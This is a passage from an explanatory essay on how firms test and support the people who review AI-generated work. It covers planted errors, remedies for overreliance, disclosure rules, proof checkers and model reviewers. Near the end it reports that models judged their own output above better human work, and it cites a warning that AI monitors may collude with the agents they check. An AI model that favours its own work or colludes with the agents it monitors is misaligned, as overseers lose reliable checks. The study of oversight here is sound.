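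with *z* equal to 1.96. The table shows the result for this manager and for some other scores.

| Errors caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

The manager who caught 14 out of 20 errors may miss anywhere from about one in seven errors to about half of them. A colleague who caught 10 may be just as good. Two reviewers who each catch 60 percent of errors in the long run would differ by four or more on a test of this size about a quarter of the time. The firm should not use this test to choose which of them to promote, although a score of 2 would be good evidence of a serious problem.

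Few firms could plant 200 errors for one person. If the manager reviews two reports a month and each contains a planted error, 20 errors take ten months and 200 take more than eight years. The manager would also learn to expect an error in every report. If only 2.9 percent of reports contained a planted error, the rate used at the airport, the manager would have to review about 690 reports to be tested on 20 errors.

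The firm could instead plant 20 different errors for each of ten reviewers. That would give it a fairly good estimate of what share of errors its reviewers catch overall, but not of which reviewers catch the most. The errors also need to be similarly difficult. In the programming study, participants fixed 8 percent of the defects in one task and 75 percent in another, so a reviewer's score could depend mostly on which errors they got.

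### People who learn the test

Some airport officers learn to recognise planted images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated a sample of these images, and about a third of the images appeared to have a visible flaw or show an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who look for such flaws can raise their scores without getting better at finding guns. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over four years, perhaps because officers improved or had seen the images before.

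An error that someone types into a model's smooth paragraph may stand out in the same way. A reviewer who finds it may also stop reading carefully, assuming the test is over.

Reviewers can also pass the test by giving the report to a model, since the AI systems in Litvak's experiment together found most of the planted errors. If the firm then takes a manager's high score as evidence of what the manager knows about pumps, the model's output is again serving as cover. If the firm relies on the manager and the model together, it should test them together. If it needs someone who can catch what the model misses, it should test the manager alone, or plant errors that the model has already failed to find.

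Tracking real errors avoids some of these problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work, how much AI helped with the review, and when anyone found defects. Reviewers cannot learn to recognise real errors as tests. But the record includes only errors that someone eventually finds, which could take years for the pump forecast.

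### Surveillance and cost

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring how well people review is workplace surveillance, and warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Some airports already reward or penalise officers for their test scores. When people's pay depends on a score, they have more reason to learn the test than to improve at the job.

A firm could reduce these risks by telling reviewers that it plants errors and by reporting results only for whole teams. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. But a firm that keeps individual scores out of promotion decisions needs another way to find out which analysts are competent.

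Testing also costs money. Suppose a programme of planted errors costs £20,000 a year, mostly to pay the experts who write them, and raises reviewers' catch rate from 30 to 50 percent. If 50 real errors come up for review each year, the firm catches ten more of them. The programme pays for itself only if a missed error costs more than £2,000 on average. A wrong pump forecast could cost far more, but a mistake in an internal newsletter probably wouldn't. In an interview published by Tuck School of Business, Shumsky gives call centres as an example of simple, low-value work where firms may reasonably rely on AI with little oversight.

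### Helping reviewers use and keep their judgment

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen ways to support people who oversee AI agents. The table shows what kind of evidence there is for some of them.

| Remedy | Purpose | Tested in trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Record your own judgment before seeing the model's | Avoid anchoring on the model's answer | Yes: people relied on AI too much less often |
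| Use a display designed for review | Direct attention to likely problems | Yes: people found errors faster but were no more accurate |
| Train people to judge AI output | Make them more sceptical of fluent text | Partly: trained doctors still did worse with bad advice, but there was no untrained group |
| Plant errors | Find out what reviewers miss | Partly: airport scores predicted results in covert tests |
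| Work regularly without AI | Keep skills in practice | No: simulation only |
| Separate reviewers from people who gain by approval | Remove a reason to approve bad work | No: argument from incentives |
| Watch whether reviewers stop asking for evidence | Notice when attention fades | No: new proposal |

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. The display increased people's confidence but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, and that combination could make an unskilled reviewer more dangerous.

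Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in code, cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Before opening the forecast, the manager of the pump report could write down how many of the 400 old pumps will probably fail in ten years. An engineer might write 200 to 300 and then be surprised to read 80. Someone who knows nothing about pumps would struggle to write any number, and might notice this before seeing the model's. In the film quiz, people rarely admitted ignorance once they had seen the model's answer.

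If the partner also records a judgment before reading the manager's comments, the two reviews are more independent, which partly answers the fifth premise. The main drawback is the time it takes, since each reviewer has to do some of the analysis before reading it. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Another limitation is that recording a judgment only helps reviewers use knowledge they already have.

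A firm can find out what an analyst knows by asking them to explain and defend the report without the tool. The manager might ask why the forecast uses 2 percent, what would change if half the pumps were thirty years old, and which figure the analyst trusts least. This addresses the second premise by providing evidence missing from the finished report.

BCG ran a small check of this kind when it asked its consultants five questions. ChatGPT had improved their code, but their answers showed no such advantage. This suggests that questions can reveal gaps that finished work hides, but not that asking them routinely would improve the work. Someone who knows pumps has to judge the answers, or a confident analyst may satisfy the examiner with a fluent explanation taken from the model. Planted errors test whether an analyst questions a figure without being prompted, which someone who can explain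 the figure when asked may not do.

Regular practice without AI addresses the fourth premise. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulated people whose skill *H* grows with practice and fades with disuse, according to the equation

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

where *D* is the share of work done by AI, *α* is how fast people learn and *β* how fast they forget. The small constant *ε*, set at 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning. In the simulation, people who had to do 20 percent of tasks without AI kept 92 percent more skill than people under no such rule. This does not mean that they kept 92 percent of their skill.

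In the equation, the benefit depends heavily on the assumed rates of learning and forgetting. With AI doing 80 percent of the work, skill settles at about 61 percent of its maximum if people learn ten times as fast as they forget, but at about 10 percent if they learn four times as fast. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single observed decline, so the simulation is weak evidence that 20 percent is the right amount of practice. It also assumes that disuse erodes skill.

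The extra time is easier to estimate. If AI cuts the time for a report from two days to one, doing every fifth report without it raises the total for five reports from five days to six. Like the Polish colonoscopy centres, the firm also sees what its staff can do alone, provided it chooses the unaided reports at random instead of letting analysts pick the easy ones.

Mitchell and colleagues would also assign reviews to people who do not benefit from approval, and drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. In the pump case, the partner who signs the report also wants to collect the fee. A reviewer with no share in that fee has less reason to approve the report without checking it carefully, so separating the roles helps with the relaxed reviewers in the fifth premise. It does not fix a blind spot. A separate reviewer may also know less about the job and lack the familiarity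 with the preparer that helped some of Asare and McDaniel's auditors. A firm with only two pump engineers may be unable to separate the roles, because both may have worked on the report.

### Making it safe to say "I don't know"

Firms can encourage reviewers to guess by counting an approval as finished work and a referral to an expert as a delay. Most tests encourage models to guess in a similar way.

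Suppose a reviewer instead earns one point for a correct verdict on a test report, loses three for a wrong one and gets nothing for referring it to an expert. A reviewer who is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from giving a verdict, which is positive only if *p* is above 75 percent. Anyone less sure than that does better to refer the report. The firm can adjust the penalty to reflect how serious a mistake would be and how much expert time it has.

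Scoring alone may not change much, since in the film quiz a similar rule with small payments had only a modest effect on people who saw AI advice. Niederhoffer and colleagues found less workslop in teams with more trust, which may mean that managers' reactions matter too. If an analyst says they cannot judge the failure rate and then loses the next interesting project, the whole team learns to keep quiet.

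If workers could safely admit that they hadn't checked a model's forecast, they could hand it in without letting anyone believe they had. This would weaken the first premise in practice. Experts would get more referrals, but these would include work that currently never reaches them.

### What disclosure rules reveal

When workers are required to disclose AI use, readers know where the work came from. A firm needs this information to build a record of the model's mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* mentions a standard proposed by Cursor for labelling AI-generated code, which could help with this tracking.

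A label disclosing AI use does not distinguish the pump expert from the novice, and it becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If 95 of every 100 reports carry it, a manager can't use it to decide which to check more closely.

A better disclosure would describe what the submitter checked and what they could not judge, such as whether the 2 percent failure rate applies to old pumps.

But penalties for honesty discourage such admissions, and mandatory disclosure led some job applicants to use AI covertly. Such a rule can leave the firm worse informed than before, because managers may assume that a person did any unlabeled work. Software that logs AI use automatically would not depend on honesty, but it would add to the surveillance and still not show whether the analyst understood the output. A firm might get more honest answers by requiring the same statement from everyone, including partners,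 and not using it to decide pay.

### Replacing reviewers with mechanical checks

All these remedies are meant to keep a capable person in the chain of review, but a firm could instead stop relying on people to check. The best argument for this comes from mathematics, where software can verify a proof step by step. Pistillo and colleagues describe OpenAI's machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced text that would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read.

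No human reviewer could have checked all that text, and none needed to, because a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Fluent writing does not affect the result, and the checker does not get tired or lose skill without practice. Where such checks exist, the third premise is mostly false, and losing the skill of checking by hand matters much less.

Software could check parts of the pump report in a similar way. It can recalculate the totals, compare the summary with the tables and look up the references. It can test the 2 percent figure only if someone who knows pumps has given it failure rates for each age to check against. The software could then apply that person's knowledge to thousands of reports, which is a much better use of a scarce engineer's time than reading each one. But it would still miss the planned closure of half the pumping stations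 unless someone had thought to include such plans.

### Replacing reviewers with models

Models can also judge work that has no mechanical test. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

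Results like these suggest that a human reviewer could do more harm than good. Out of 100 of the difficult cases, the system diagnoses 83 correctly. If a doctor reviews all 100 and corrects six of the wrong diagnoses, but changes more than six of the right ones to wrong ones, the review makes the results worse. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment made results worse in this way when they overruled the more accurate AI.

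But the comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, according to the Korean news report 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. The study also tested how well the system makes diagnoses, not how well it finds mistakes in someone else's.

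A model that is good at producing work may still be a biased judge of it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A firm that uses the same model to write and review its reports therefore risks approving the model's mistakes. The reviewing model might even recommend changing an engineer's corrected figure back to 2 percent.

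The quality gap may close soon. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65 percent for the two leading models. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. But a model that does better work will not necessarily judge other people's work more fairly.

Another risk is that the reviewing model shares errors with the model it checks. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, 100 of them wrong, and a second model catches 90 percent of the errors it doesn't share. If the two share no errors, 10 wrong reports get through. If 40 of the errors come from a false claim that both models learned, the second model misses those 40 and 6 of the other 60, so 46 get through. Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap but will not remove it if both models learned the same false failure rate from the same websites. Pistillo and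 colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, or even collude with them.

Human reviewers can share blind spots too, and they are harder to test. A firm can test a model on 500 reports in an afternoon, so the model's score is much less uncertain than a manager's, which comes from a small sample. If the model passes, the firm can tell clients that a machine checked the report, which is more honest than naming a reviewer who cannot judge it.

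### Who judges the checker

Someone still has to write the test for the model and decide which answers are right. A second model could do this, but then someone has to test that model. Adding more models does not help if they all wrongly accept 2 percent for old pumps.

The firm can escape this regress by comparing the checker's verdicts with evidence that does not depend on another model's opinion, such as the known result of a calculation, a patient's confirmed diagnosis or a utility's maintenance records. This still takes some expertise, but less than reviewing every report, since one engineer could write a test that covers many of them. The procedure in *Known Good, Known Bad* starts by establishing the right answer independently, and a firm with nobody who understands pumps cannot do that for a new forecast. The firm could instead use forecasts from ten years ago whose outcomes the utility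 has recorded, as long as the pumps it is asked about now are similar to the ones that failed then.
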